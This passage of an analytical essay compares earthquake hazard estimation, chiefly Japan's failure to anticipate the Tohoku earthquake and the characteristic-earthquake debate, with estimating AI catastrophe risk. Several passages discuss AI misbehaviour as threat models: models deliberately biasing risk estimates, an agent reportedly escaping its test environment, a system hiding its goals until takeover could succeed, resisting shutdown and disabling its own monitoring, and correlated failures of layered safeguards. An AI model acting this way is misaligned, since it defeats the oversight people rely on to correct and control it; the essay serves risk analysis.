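Even a large panel might contain little independent information. Rosenberg and colleagues found that a highly informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Relying on peers in this way may be sensible, since trusted colleagues might have learned something new, but it means the forecasts share errors. If the errors in eleven forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is no more precise than that of two independent forecasts. Seismologists have a similar problem with ground-motion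 models fitted to the same recordings.

The 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe considered three sources of estimates: specialists, forecasters and AI models that play the part of experts. Few specialists understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. It is unclear whether good general forecasters can estimate how much an AI system helps with one technical step of an attack. AI models are cheap and available, but their answers reflect their training data, and using them to judge the danger of similar systems is circular. More capable models might also bias their answers deliberately. Policymakers may trust AI models less than human experts, however accurate the models are.

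The workshop also discussed Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted better. Weather forecasters can use it because they soon learn whether they were right. For AI, analysts could only score predictions about events smaller or earlier than a catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The experts' closer forecast is a reason to give them somewhat more weight on the speed of progress, but it helps little in judging whether AI will develop dangerous goals.

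### The case against a tree

Like UCERF3, an AI tree could have thousands of paths and still leave things out. The invented tree above covers dangerous goals but not a terrorist who misuses an obedient AI system. Other plausible futures are hard to put on any branch. Several sceptics in the 2023 study, for example, thought people and AI might gradually merge, in a way that didn't fit the institute's questions.

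Weights can also hide political choices. In the invented tree, reducing the weight on common dangerous goals from 0.3 to 0.1 would lower the mean annual rate under current policy from 0.0028 to 0.0011. If a regulator had set a limit of 0.002, current policy would become acceptable without any new evidence. Companies and campaigners would have reason to fight over that weight, and over who sits on the panel that chooses it, while presenting their arguments as technical. Publishing each path's rate and the reasons for its weight would make such lobbying easier to spot but wouldn't stop it.

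The most serious difficulty arises when experts with different worldviews disagree on every node at once. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps. A concerned expert who gives each step a 67 percent chance gets a total of 20 percent, while a sceptic who gives each step 19 percent gets 0.13 percent. These invented figures nearly reproduce the gap in the 2023 study, although the two experts differ by less than a factor of four on each step. If the sceptic accepted the concerned expert's figure for one step, the sceptic's total would still be less than 0.5 percent. This may partly explain why no single crux closed much of the gap.

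It also makes an ordinary tree misleading. Averaging the two experts' answers at each node gives 43 percent for each step and 3.4 percent for the whole chain, while averaging their totals gives about 10 percent. The first result is lower because most paths through the tree mix the two experts' answers into combinations that neither believes. Livermore made a similar mistake when it drew the two constants of the Gutenberg–Richter law independently.

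Analysts can avoid this by making the worldview the first node and letting later weights depend on it. But the result then depends mostly on the weights given to the worldviews, which existing data can hardly determine. Reducing the concerned worldview's weight from 50 to 25 percent would halve the average, from about 10 to 5 percent.

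## Why did Japan's hazard maps miss the Tohoku earthquake?

Japan's hazard maps missed the Tohoku earthquake of March 2011 because the seismologists who supplied the maps' inputs thought a magnitude 9 earthquake could not happen there. This belief was widespread in Japan, and the earthquake record, a physical theory and a model of the fault all seemed to support it. Adjusting the weights in a logic tree would not have helped, because analysts can give weight only to models included in the tree.

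### The forecasts and the earthquake

The Pacific plate slides beneath north-eastern Japan at the Japan Trench. The government's Earthquake Research Committee divided this boundary into segments about 150 km long and used past earthquakes to estimate the size and timing of the next one on each. Stein, Geller and Liu (2012) report in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* that the committee gave a 99 percent chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 off Miyagi Prefecture within 30 years. The committee expected the largest earthquake on each segment to have a magnitude between 7 and 8.

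The national hazard map converted such forecasts into probabilities of shaking. In the 2010 version, some places in Tohoku, the region facing the trench, had less than a 0.1 percent chance in 30 years of shaking at "6-lower" on a Japanese scale that goes up to 7, which corresponds to a return period of more than 30,000 years. Shaking of that strength can damage even well-built structures. This low probability is compatible with the 99 percent forecast, because that forecast was for an earthquake under the sea, not for strong shaking at a particular place on land.

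On March 11, 2011, five fault segments broke together in a magnitude 9 earthquake. It released about 150 times the energy of the expected magnitude 7.5 earthquake, and strong shaking reached places where the map had shown less than a 0.1 percent probability of it. The tsunami poured over 10-metre sea walls and left more than 19,000 people dead or missing. In the city of Kamaishi, which had a $1.6 billion breakwater, 935 people died. Many of them could have left after the warnings but thought the breakwater would protect them.

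### A record too short to show the maximum

The largest earthquake in a record shows only that the maximum possible size is at least that large. Stein and Friedrich (2014) point out that the size of the largest recorded earthquake tends to depend on the length of the record. In a 100-year record, the largest earthquake is usually about the size that occurs once in 100 years.

Magnitude 9 earthquakes happen less than once a decade worldwide, and seismologists have had recordings good enough to measure them only since about 1950. If a trench produces one every 500 years on average, 60 years of recordings have an 89 percent chance of containing none. Written history in northern Japan covers about 1,000 years, but it had no well-documented magnitude 9 earthquake either. *How big, how bad, how often* (Wong, 2013) suggests that many experts were "anchored" to this record and took the absence of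 such an earthquake as a sign that it was very unlikely or impossible.

*Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts During the Tohoku Sequence* (Kagan and Jackson, 2012) compares two ways of estimating the corner magnitude, near which large earthquakes become rarer than the Gutenberg–Richter law predicts. The first fits a curve to recorded earthquakes. The largest one near Tohoku between 1977 and 2010 had a magnitude of 7.7. The second starts from how fast the plates move. This motion builds up strain that earthquakes have to release, so if the recorded ones release too little, larger ones must eventually release the rest.

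| Method | Corner magnitude from data up to 2010 | After the Tohoku earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Curve fitted to recorded earthquakes | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Plate motion | 9.3 | 9.3 |

A single earthquake changed the first estimate by more than three units and barely affected the second. Kagan and Jackson published this comparison after the earthquake, when it was easy to see which method to prefer. But before 2011, they and their colleagues had published estimated magnitudes of 8.5 to 9.6 for the largest earthquakes on plate boundaries of this kind.

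By one estimate, the Tohoku area has an earthquake of magnitude 9 or more about every 350 years, or an 8 percent chance in any 30 years. That rate may be too high. If the last such earthquake before 2011 was in 869, the chance of a gap that long would be only 3 to 5 percent at that rate. Other researchers have suggested intervals of up to 1,000 years. Even a 1,000-year interval implies a 3 percent chance in 30 years, which is at least 30 times the map's figure for strong shaking in some of the places that shook strongly in 2011.

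### A theory fitted to the same record

In 1980 two seismologists, Ruff and Kanamori, compared the largest known earthquake at each trench with the age and speed of the plate sliding under it. Magnitude 9 earthquakes appeared only where the plate was less than 80 million years old and moved faster than 50 mm a year. This seemed plausible because a young plate is warmer and more buoyant, and a fast one creates more friction, so both might make the two plates grip each other more tightly and break in larger earthquakes. By this rule, the Japan Trench could not produce a magnitude 9 earthquake.

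In December 2004 an earthquake of magnitude 9.3 struck off Sumatra, where the theory allowed a maximum of about 8. Researchers then rechecked the theory with better measurements of plate motion and more evidence about old earthquakes, and they no longer found the pattern. By 2007 some had concluded that many or all such trenches might produce a magnitude 9 earthquake. The Japanese map of 2010 still did not include one off Tohoku.

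Ruff and Kanamori had derived the theory, which seemed to confirm what the record suggested, from a similarly short record. Their data included magnitude 9 earthquakes only at trenches where one had happened recently enough for people to know about it. Seismologists who cited both the record and the theory were therefore largely counting the same evidence twice.

Seismologists also explained the missing strain by assuming that, where recorded earthquakes accounted for only part of the plate motion, the plates had slid the rest of the way without earthquakes. At the Kuril Trench, just north of the Japan Trench, the largest recorded earthquakes accounted for about a third of the motion. Researchers later found deposits from ancient tsunamis there, which showed that much larger earthquakes had released a good part of the remainder.

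### Segments that broke together

The committee's model also assumed that the segments off Tohoku would not break at the same time. Wong uses a South American example to show how a short record can encourage this assumption. In 1906, three neighbouring stretches of a plate boundary broke together in an earthquake of magnitude 8.8. The same stretches broke separately in 1942, 1958 and 1979, in earthquakes of magnitude 7.7 to 7.9. If the record had begun after 1906, seismologists might have concluded that this boundary produced nothing larger than magnitude 8.

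The 1906 earthquake had about ten times the seismic moment of the three later ones combined. When several segments break at once, the ground also slips farther on each of them. The height a tsunami reaches on land is typically about twice the slip, so the assumption that segments break separately led to sea walls that were too low as well as an incorrect map. Seismologists in Japan knew that segments could break together, because this had happened several times at the Nankai Trough to the south.

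### Evidence that did not reach the map

A large tsunami struck the Tohoku coast in the year 869. In 2001 researchers described the deposits it had left and suggested that it came from an earthquake similar to the one that struck in 2011. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) points to a 1974 catalogue of Pacific tsunamis that had already given the 869 earthquake a magnitude of about 8.6 and cited 19 earlier studies of it. Some villages also had stone tablets that marked how high past tsunamis had come and warned people not to build any lower.

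By 2010, satellite measurements showed that strain was building up off Tohoku much faster than it would if the plates were mostly sliding without causing earthquakes. The same discrepancy had misled seismologists at the Kuril Trench. Together, the deposits and the strain measurements gave the committee good reason to include a magnitude 9 earthquake as a possibility, although they didn't prove that one was coming, and Wong accepts that the evidence from the deposits was limited.

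### The tsunami estimates for Fukushima

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, also underestimated the danger, although its staff had produced higher estimates. Synolakis and Kânoğlu compare the plant with Onagawa, a nuclear plant farther north on the same coast.

| | Fukushima Daiichi | Onagawa |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami height estimated before 2011 | 6.1 m | 13.6 m |
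| Tsunami height in 2011 | 13 m | 13 m |
| Height of the site | 10–13 m | 14.8 m |
| Emergency generators damaged | 12 of 13 | 2 of 8 |

Three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi, while the Onagawa plant survived almost undamaged. Synolakis and Kânoğlu could find no explanation for why plants so close together relied on such different assumptions. They also think TEPCO's analysis contained mistakes that almost nobody with experience in tsunami engineering would have made.

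In 2008 TEPCO made two sets of calculations from different data, according to USC Today. By both estimates, a tsunami could exceed 8.4 metres and might exceed 10. Yet when TEPCO reassessed the plant after Chile's magnitude 8.8 earthquake in 2010, it used a maximum tsunami height of 5.7 metres. The head of earthquake safety at Japan's nuclear regulator said he first saw the higher estimates on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami.

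Japanese courts have declined to hold TEPCO's executives responsible. CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* reports that the Supreme Court found two of them not guilty of manslaughter in March 2025. That June, the Tokyo High Court overturned an order for four former executives to pay 13 trillion yen in damages. The judges considered the tsunami's size unforeseeable, despite a 2002 government earthquake assessment that pointed to waves of up to 15.6 metres, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports that the court did not consider such long-term predictions "pressing data" that required immediate action.

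The courts were deciding whether executives had broken a legal duty, not whether the plant's engineering was sound. Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue that simple steps would have given the plant a chance to shut down safely.

### Was the method to blame?

Robert Geller, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo, argued in April 2011 that the map's failure was part of a pattern. The map showed the greatest danger along the Nankai Trough, but every earthquake since 1979 that killed ten or more people in Japan had struck where the map showed a relatively low probability. Geller concluded that the map and the methods behind it were "flawed and should be discarded". Science 2.0 reports that he also thought seismologists could not reliably tell which parts of Japan were at greater risk.

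In *Bad Assumptions or Bad Luck* (2011), Stein, Geller and Liu called for testing hazard maps against simple alternatives, such as a map that spreads earthquakes evenly across a region. They suspected that Japan's map would perform worse. According to the Royal Astronomical Society's *Asking tough questions to improve earthquake hazard assessment* (2016), Japan's map does perform worse in some ways than a map with the same hazard everywhere.

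In *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?* (2012), Hanks, Beroza and Toda replied that the critics had confused observations of earthquakes with calculations of shaking. This is a fair objection to Geller's comparison. Deaths in an earthquake depend on tsunamis, buildings and where people live as well as on shaking, but the map shows only how likely strong shaking is at each place. Strong shaking should also occasionally reach places where the map gives it a low probability. Hanks and colleagues call unforeseen earthquakes "a simple fact of life, not a failure of PSHA". In *Comment on "Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it"* (2013), Frankel likewise treats unexpectedly strong shaking as a rare event that a map allows for.

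Bad luck is a weak defence of the map in the case of Tohoku. If a magnitude 9 earthquake happens there every 350 to 1,000 years, the chance of one in 30 years was 3 to 8 percent. The map gave less than a 0.1 percent chance of the shaking it caused. The earthquake was therefore roughly 30 or more times as likely under that recurrence rate as under the map. Someone who had thought the map ten times as likely to be right as the recurrence rate should have ended up thinking it about a third as likely. Mapmakers don't usually treat such events as bad luck either. Stein and Friedrich note that they tend to revise their maps after a surprise.

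Wong, who worked on seismic hazard at an engineering firm, blames the inputs rather than the method, and believes that anyone who followed the 1997 SSHAC guide would have considered a magnitude 9 earthquake. This is plausible, but considering one might not have changed the map much. The guide asked analysts to represent the views of informed specialists, and most of those in Japan thought such an earthquake very unlikely. If the analysts had given a 10 percent weight to the hypothesis that a magnitude 9 earthquake happens every 1,000 years, the mean chance of strong shaking within 30 years in the low-hazard places would have risen to about 0.3 percent. The median would have stayed below 0.1 percent, and Nankai would still have looked far more dangerous.

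The criticism does not refute Cornell's calculation, which would have produced a higher hazard if the committee had included the larger earthquake. Geller objects to the characteristic earthquake and seismic gap models, which are inputs that analysts can replace. But blaming the inputs does not fully clear the method, because it needs a maximum or corner magnitude for every source, and Stein and Friedrich say there is no theoretical basis for inferring the maximum. And if defenders can blame every failure on the inputs, no failure can count against the method. The evidence from Tohoku best fits a middle position that Stein and Friedrich describe, in which the calculation is reasonable in principle but some of its inputs are poorly known or even unknowable.

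### The same errors in estimates of AI risk

The worst AI incident so far is a poor guide to the worst possible one. Even if AI disasters with more than 10,000 deaths happened once in 50 years on average, there would probably have been none in the few years since chatbots came into wide use. Kagan and Jackson made up for a short earthquake record by using plate motion, but nothing similar limits how much harm AI can cause. Analysts could instead look at exposure, such as how many hospitals or power companies depend on one AI model. This would help them judge how large a disaster might be, though not how often to expect one.

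Analysts can also rule out the extreme case too early because they favour a particular theory. Some optimists, for example, expect, perhaps correctly, that AI will improve gradually enough for people to fix each problem before the next one arrives. An analyst who is 90 percent confident that this rules out a catastrophe should still not set the rate to zero, because the mean rate would come entirely from the 10 percent chance that it doesn't. If the main evidence for the theory is that AI incidents have been mild so far, citing both the theory and the mild record counts the same evidence twice, as happened at the Japan Trench.

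The response to Sumatra suggests that when a theory fails in one place, analysts should revise it everywhere. Once an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment, every risk model that assumed AI agents could not do this needed revision, including models of other companies' systems.

Jackson and colleagues found that AI risk models already commonly treat failures as independent. In a hypothetical case, a developer has three safeguards against misuse: its AI model refuses dangerous requests, a second model monitors the answers, and a person reviews suspicious cases. If each safeguard misses one dangerous request in 100 and they fail independently, only one in a million gets past all three.

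But the two models may have similar training, so a request that gets past one may get past the other, and the reviewer sees only what the monitor flags. If one request in 1,000 gets past all three for reasons like these, the failure rate is 1,000 times as high as the independent calculation suggests. Making each safeguard ten times as reliable in its independent failures would hardly help. Those failures would coincide once in a billion requests instead of once in a million, but one request in 1,000 would still get past all three for the shared reasons.

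Such a calculation would have been badly wrong for the generators at Fukushima. If each of the 13 had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about one in 78 billion trillion. One tsunami damaged 12 of them. A useful estimate needed the probability that a flood would reach the generators, which no amount of data on ordinary breakdowns could have provided.

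Pathways can also fail together, as the segments of the Japan Trench did. Suppose hospitals, power companies, water suppliers and banks all use the same AI model. If analysts give each sector its own pathway and assume none could cause more than 10,000 deaths, their hazard curve will fall to zero above 10,000 deaths, however carefully they estimate the rates. But a flaw in the shared model could disrupt all four sectors in the same week. The total might well exceed 40,000, because hospitals without working computers would have to treat people injured in a blackout. Analysts should therefore include the joint failure as a separate pathway with its own rate, much as UCERF3 included earthquakes that spread from one fault to another.

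Finally, important warnings may never reach the official model. TEPCO had its higher tsunami estimates for about three years before the regulator's head of earthquake safety saw them. Similarly, laws that require AI companies to report incidents might not reveal their internal estimates of events that haven't happened yet. Regulators could ask for those estimates, including any the companies decided not to use.

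They would also need a way to check what they received. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that Chubu Electric manipulated earthquake data for years to make two reactors meet requirements. Investigators found that senior managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team seeking the permit, which may have pushed staff into wrongdoing. The company began investigating after a whistleblower's tip.

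The comparison between Tohoku and AI is weak in several ways. The earthquake missing from Japan's map was a larger version of a familiar event, and Wong lists seven earlier earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more elsewhere in the world. AI analysts have no past AI catastrophes to learn from, and the worst outcome may differ in kind from anything in the record. The warnings about Tohoku also included physical evidence, such as tsunami deposits and strain measurements, while warnings about AI consist mostly of arguments, test results and small incidents. It is hard to tell beforehand which of these matter. In hindsight, the tsunami of 869 looks like a decisive warning, partly because people forget warnings that came to nothing.

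Estimates of AI risk could also be too high. Japan's official forecasts left out the extreme case, whereas human extinction is already prominent in debates about AI. Hazard maps, too, sometimes seem to overstate the danger. The Royal Astronomical Society notes that Italy's map predicts much stronger shaking than people have observed there in the past 2,000 years. An analyst who responded to Tohoku by adding every imaginable disaster to an AI hazard curve, without evidence for the rates, could produce a curve that is far too high.

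## Do small events reveal how often the largest ones happen?

Small events reveal how often the largest ones happen only if both have the same causes. Seismologists have argued for more than 40 years about whether this is true of earthquakes. Most of the evidence now supports estimating the rate of large earthquakes from small ones, although some faults may be exceptions. AI analysts face the same question, because they have records of many minor incidents and no catastrophes. Even if both would have the same causes, the data are too poor to show how often to expect a catastrophe.

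### Two models of the largest earthquakes

Under the Gutenberg–Richter view, a large earthquake is a small one that kept growing, so seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes happen near a fault by counting the small ones and extrapolating. Under the characteristic view, each fault segment produces large earthquakes of its own typical size at fairly regular intervals, and extrapolating from small earthquakes underestimates their rate.

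The characteristic view came largely from trenches that geologists dug across faults to date the layers of sediment that past earthquakes had displaced. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026), a review, traces the idea to such work on the San Andreas Fault in California and the Wasatch Fault in Utah. On some major faults, the trench evidence implied more large earthquakes than the present number of small ones would suggest.

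The choice between the two models matters most at the extreme end of the hazard curve. In Baker's example, a single source 10 km from a site produces 0.02 earthquakes a year between magnitudes 5 and 8. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more happens there about every 5,500 years. If trenches showed that these large earthquakes were five times as frequent, then under Baker's ground-motion formula the rate of shaking above 0.2 g would rise by about 11 percent, but the rate above 1 g would nearly triple.

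If analysts calculate earthquake rates from fault slip instead, the characteristic model also lowers the estimated rate of moderate earthquakes, because the large ones account for more of the slip. Analysts still use the model. For example, *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Assessment of Palghar District, Maharashtra, India* (2026) applies it to one source zone where the Gutenberg–Richter law did not fit the record well.

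### Parkfield and the seismic gaps

The best-known test of the characteristic model took place at Parkfield, on the San Andreas Fault. Seismologists had identified six similar earthquakes there, each of about magnitude 6. In 1985 they gave a 95 percent probability that another would occur before 1993, but it didn't occur until 2004.

Kagan, Jackson and Geller (2012) argue in *Characteristic Earthquake Model, 1884–2011, R.I.P.* that the prediction had worse problems than the earthquake's late arrival. A California seismic network had recorded only two of the six earthquakes. Published descriptions of the expected earthquake varied so much that almost any shock between magnitude 5.5 and 7.5 that broke more than 20 km of the fault would have matched one of them. The earthquakes recorded near Parkfield from 1967 to 2005 also fit the Gutenberg–Richter law, without the surplus at magnitude 6 that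 the characteristic model implies.

Forecasts for the whole Pacific Rim were a better test than Parkfield, which is only one place. They used the seismic gap model, which assumes that a segment is due for a large earthquake if it has not had one for a long time. The seismologist Nishenko gave probabilities of characteristic earthquakes in about 100 zones, starting in 1989. Kagan and Jackson (1995), in *New Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, checked the results after five years. The forecast implied 9.2 characteristic earthquakes, but only two happened. If the forecast had been right and the earthquakes independent, the chance of two or fewer would have been about 0.5 percent.

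Kagan and Jackson found three reasons for the excess. The forecast included some zones because they had already had two or more large earthquakes, and this selection made their rates look higher than they were. The forecast also assumed that characteristic earthquakes released all the slip in a zone, although smaller and larger ones release a considerable part of it. Finally, it ignored the quiet time before the first known earthquake and after the last. If a 300-year record has earthquakes in years 100 and 180, the interval between them is 80 years, but the record averages only one every 150 years.

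Rong, Jackson and Kagan (2003), in *Seismic gaps and earthquakes*, tested Nishenko's forecast again, along with a 1979 forecast that had sorted 125 zones by their potential for large earthquakes, and both failed. A recent large earthquake had not made a zone safer, and if anything, the gaps had a lower potential for earthquakes than other zones. When the researchers counted earthquakes up to half a magnitude smaller than Nishenko had specified, the total roughly matched his forecast, but the forecast still did worse than one that assumed random timing.

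Kagan, Jackson and Geller concluded that seismologists should abandon the characteristic model unless its supporters could state it in a form testable against future earthquakes. They argued that it overestimates the rate of earthquakes of the characteristic size and underestimates the rate of larger ones, such as those off Sumatra in 2004 and Tohoku in 2011, which broke through supposed boundaries between segments.

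The gap forecasts mainly tested the timing of earthquakes and the size that analysts had assigned to each zone. A fault could still produce more large earthquakes than its small ones suggest, even if the large ones occur irregularly. This part of the hypothesis matters most to anyone extrapolating from small events.

### A test against 93 years of earthquakes

*Testing characteristic magnitude distributions in modern PSHA models* (Page, Milner and Field, 2026) compares the 2023 US national model, NSHM23, with earthquakes in the western United States over the past 93 years. In regions where the model has characteristic distributions, it predicts more large earthquakes than were observed, and the difference is outside the model's confidence limits. California's earlier model, UCERF3, has similar discrepancies. The mix of magnitudes near faults did not differ significantly from the mix elsewhere.

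This is strong evidence, partly because Milner and Field had worked on NSHM23 themselves. Page and colleagues note that a characteristic distribution can appear without modellers choosing it, when they combine a few decades of data on small earthquakes with geological estimates of how fast a fault moves over thousands of years.

The trench evidence is still unexplained, and studies disagree about which model fits better. Wesnousky (1994), in *The Gutenberg-Richter or Characteristic Earthquake Distribution, Which is it?*, compared trench and slip data with recorded earthquakes on five faults in southern California. Four of them, including the San Andreas, fit the characteristic model, and the San Jacinto fit the Gutenberg–Richter law. But *Southern San Andreas Fault seismicity is consistent with the Gutenberg-Richter magnitude-frequency distribution* (2015) concludes that part of the San Andreas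 also fits the Gutenberg–Richter law. *Is there a basis for preferring characteristic earthquakes over a Gutenberg–Richter distribution* (2009) finds that both models fit the main data equally well, and recommends giving the Gutenberg–Richter law at least equal weight in forecasts.

Kagan, Jackson and Geller distrust earthquake records from trenches dug across faults, because an earthquake may not displace the ground at the trench and two earthquakes close together in time can look like one. These are good reasons to doubt that large earthquakes recur regularly, but weaker reasons to doubt that they are frequent, because both problems lead geologists to count too few.

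*Testing Magnitude Distributions Near Faults in Modern PSHA Models* (Page and Milner, 2025) suggests that earthquake rates near faults change greatly over time. Suppose a fault averages one magnitude 5 earthquake every 10 years and one magnitude 7 every 1,000 years, consistent with the Gutenberg–Richter law. During a quiet period, it has a magnitude 5 only every 50 years. A seismologist extrapolating from that period would expect a magnitude 7 every 5,000 years, but the trenches would show one every 1,000. The fault would look characteristic even though it followed the Gutenberg–Richter law in the long run.

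This would explain the trench evidence, but it also makes the 93-year comparison less conclusive. If rates change that much, NSHM23 could be right about the long-term rate of large earthquakes and still predict more than occur in an unusually quiet century.

The ratio of small to large earthquakes may differ from fault to fault. *Bayesian on-fault b-value estimates inferred from paleoseismology and the NSHM23-WUS model* (Milner, Page and Field, 2026) reports preliminary results in which trench data on the northern San Andreas fit best with b near 0, which makes large earthquakes about as common as smaller ones. A b near 1 fit better on the San Jacinto fault and on the Wasatch, which was one of the faults that inspired the characteristic model.

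Because records are short in many regions, some researchers have turned to artificial faults. *A Laboratory Perspective on the Gutenberg-Richter and Characteristic Earthquake Models* uses a friction experiment with glass beads. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (Li, Sornette and colleagues, 2024) describes computer simulations with two kinds of rupture. Some soon stop by themselves, reaching a magnitude of about 6 to 6.5 at most, while others continue until a strong barrier stops them. If real faults behave this way, the Gutenberg–Richter law may describe only the ruptures that stop by themselves, and extrapolating it to the largest earthquakes would be a mistake. Unlike real faults, however, the simulated ones were uniform.

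The 2026 review calls the characteristic model an oversimplification, which seems fair. An analyst with no other information should start from the Gutenberg–Richter law, but giving the characteristic model no weight in a logic tree would be overconfident.

### The 2025 Kamchatka earthquake

On July 29, 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, in nearly the same place as one of magnitude 8.8 to 9.0 in 1952. *Simple unilateral rupture of the great Mw 8.8 2025 Kamchatka earthquake* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that both began at the north-eastern end of the area that broke, after many smaller shocks nearby. According to the Seismological Society of America's *Massive Kamchatka Earthquake Has Extended Rupture That Overlaps 1952 Event* (2026), another team thinks a structural feature of the plate boundary may control how far these ruptures spread. So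 far, the two earthquakes resemble the characteristic earthquake pattern.

Under the seismic gap model, the area would have seemed fairly safe in 2025, only 73 years after the 1952 earthquake. The plates there converge at about 8 cm a year, so roughly 6 metres of movement had built up since then. But the fault slipped by as much as 14 metres in 2025, which would take 175 years to build up. Yagi, Fukahata and colleagues conclude in *Breaking the Cycle* that the 1952 earthquake left much of the older strain in place, and that current forecasts do not allow for leftover strain.

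The two earthquakes were not identical either, since the 1952 earthquake sent a larger tsunami to Hawaii. Kamchatka is therefore some evidence that a plate boundary can produce repeated earthquakes of similar size, and further evidence that they don't come at regular intervals. Two earthquakes provide little evidence about whether large ones are more common there than one would predict from the small ones.

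### Is loss of control the tail of ordinary AI incidents?

For AI, the corresponding question is whether a permanent loss of human control would be an extreme version of incidents that already happen or would have separate causes.

A much larger loss of control might be an extreme version of incidents such as the OpenAI agent's hacking of Hugging Face, with the same failures occurring in a more capable system when nobody could stop it. If so, each small incident is evidence about the large one, and fixing the causes of small incidents should make the large one less likely.

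AI takeovers may belong to a separate class from smaller incidents, because a system capable of taking over might behave well until it was likely to succeed, and so cause no small incidents first. There might also be a threshold at which systems can resist being shut down. Developers can shut down a weaker system that misbehaves, which limits the damage, but past that threshold there may be nothing to stop the damage from growing. The record would then contain many small incidents and perhaps one enormous one, with little in between. Most incidents in the databases, such as voice-clone fraud, also have nothing to do with losing control of an AI system, so they are not small versions of a takeover.

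Both arguments could be right, the first about a gradual loss of control through many uncorrected failures and the second about a sudden takeover by a system that had hidden its goals.

### Dragon kings

Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, calls extreme events that do not belong to the same distribution as the rest "dragon-kings". They are "kings" because some monarchs are far richer than the distribution of their subjects' wealth would suggest, and "dragons" because they are a different kind of animal. Paris is one example because it is several times larger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest. Another is the final rupture of a material under constant load. The material first forms many small cracks whose energies follow a regular pattern, then breaks apart and releases many times more energy than any earlier crack.

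Stock market crashes show how such events can arise from ordinary ones. In Sornette's example, the Nasdaq index falls by 10 percent in a day about once in four years. If daily falls were independent, three of these in a row would happen about once in 4 million years. Crashes of that size have happened many times around the world in recent decades, because one large fall can make the next more likely. An AI system that disabled its own monitoring could similarly make further failures more likely, since each would be harder to notice and correct.

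In 2009 Sornette classified characteristic earthquakes as dragon kings. Later work defines dragon-king earthquakes as earthquakes that extend beyond individual fault segments, and the 2026 review calls the evidence for them suggestive but not definitive. The evidence from nuclear power is more relevant to AI because it concerns a technology that people keep trying to make safer.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 nuclear accidents and put a cost on each. Among those that cost at least $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the most expensive accidents became more extreme. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60 percent of the total cost of all 174. The researchers suggest that better safety measures may prevent small accidents but lead to occasional very large ones, although the median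 may also have fallen because operators began to report more small accidents. Both this paper and *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) found that the largest radiation releases were too large to fit the pattern of the others. Only 33 of the accidents had a score for radiation, so this finding is based on very few events.

If AI safety measures work in a similar way, the number of incidents could fall while the risk of catastrophe stayed the same or rose. A regulator who extrapolated from the falling number would wrongly conclude that catastrophe had become less likely.

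### Would there be a warning shot?

In discussions of AI risk, a "warning shot" is an AI disaster bad enough to make people act but small enough to leave them time to act. Whether to expect one depends on whether small and large AI disasters would have the same causes.

Suppose the costs of AI disasters all follow one distribution, in which events above $1 billion are about 126 times as common as events above $1 trillion. The first event above $1 billion then has less than a 1 percent chance of exceeding $1 trillion, so a smaller disaster would almost certainly come first as a warning. Now suppose instead that loss of control is a separate pathway with a rate of 0.01 a year, and that ordinary AI disasters above $1 billion happen at a rate of 0.1 a year (both rates are invented). The chance that loss of control comes first is then 0.01/0.11, or about 9 percent.

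Even in the other 91 percent of cases, the ordinary disaster might be a bad warning. A ransomware attack that cost $1 billion would probably lead to better computer security, but people would learn little from it about whether AI systems hide their goals. People may also ignore a good warning, as Japan's mapmakers did after the 2004 Sumatra earthquake.

Sornette is more hopeful about prediction. He argues that dragon kings may produce signs that ordinary events do not, because they come from different mechanisms. For AI, this is a reason to watch for particular abilities, such as evading monitoring or resisting shutdown, even if they have caused no damage yet.

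### How far can incident data be extrapolated?

Suppose for now that all AI incidents do belong to one distribution. A common choice for events that vary enormously in size is a power law:

N(x) = N₀ (x₀ / x)^α

N(x) is the number of events a year larger than x, and N₀ is the number larger than some smaller size x₀. The tail exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. The Gutenberg–Richter law is also a power law, with an exponent of about two-thirds for seismic moment when b = 1.

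The table starts from an invented 100 AI incidents a year that each cost more than $1 million.

| Tail exponent | Events a year above $1 billion | Events a year above $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 1.3 | 0.013 | 0.0000016 |

The return period for an event above $1 billion ranges from about 15 months to almost 80 years. For an event above $1 trillion, it ranges from about 160 years to more than 600,000 years.

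Even a year of perfect data would leave the rate of the largest events uncertain. If the true exponent is 1, an estimate from 100 incidents has a standard error of about 0.1, so values from 0.8 to 1.2 would be plausible. Across that range, the estimated rate of events above $1 billion varies by a factor of 16, and the rate above $1 trillion by a factor of about 250. Ten years of data would narrow the range considerably, but only if the exponent stayed the same throughout and the power law continued far beyond the largest incident on record.

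Leaving out small incidents can also make large ones seem more likely. Suppose the exponent is 1 and half of the incidents that cost between $1 million and $10 million are missing from the database. The remaining incidents are larger on average, so the standard estimate of the exponent falls to about 0.83, and the extrapolated rate of incidents above $1 billion rises from 0.1 to about 0.18 a year. Wheatley and colleagues saw the exponent fall in the same way when they included small nuclear accidents, which often go unreported.

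### Size distributions for AI and cyber incidents

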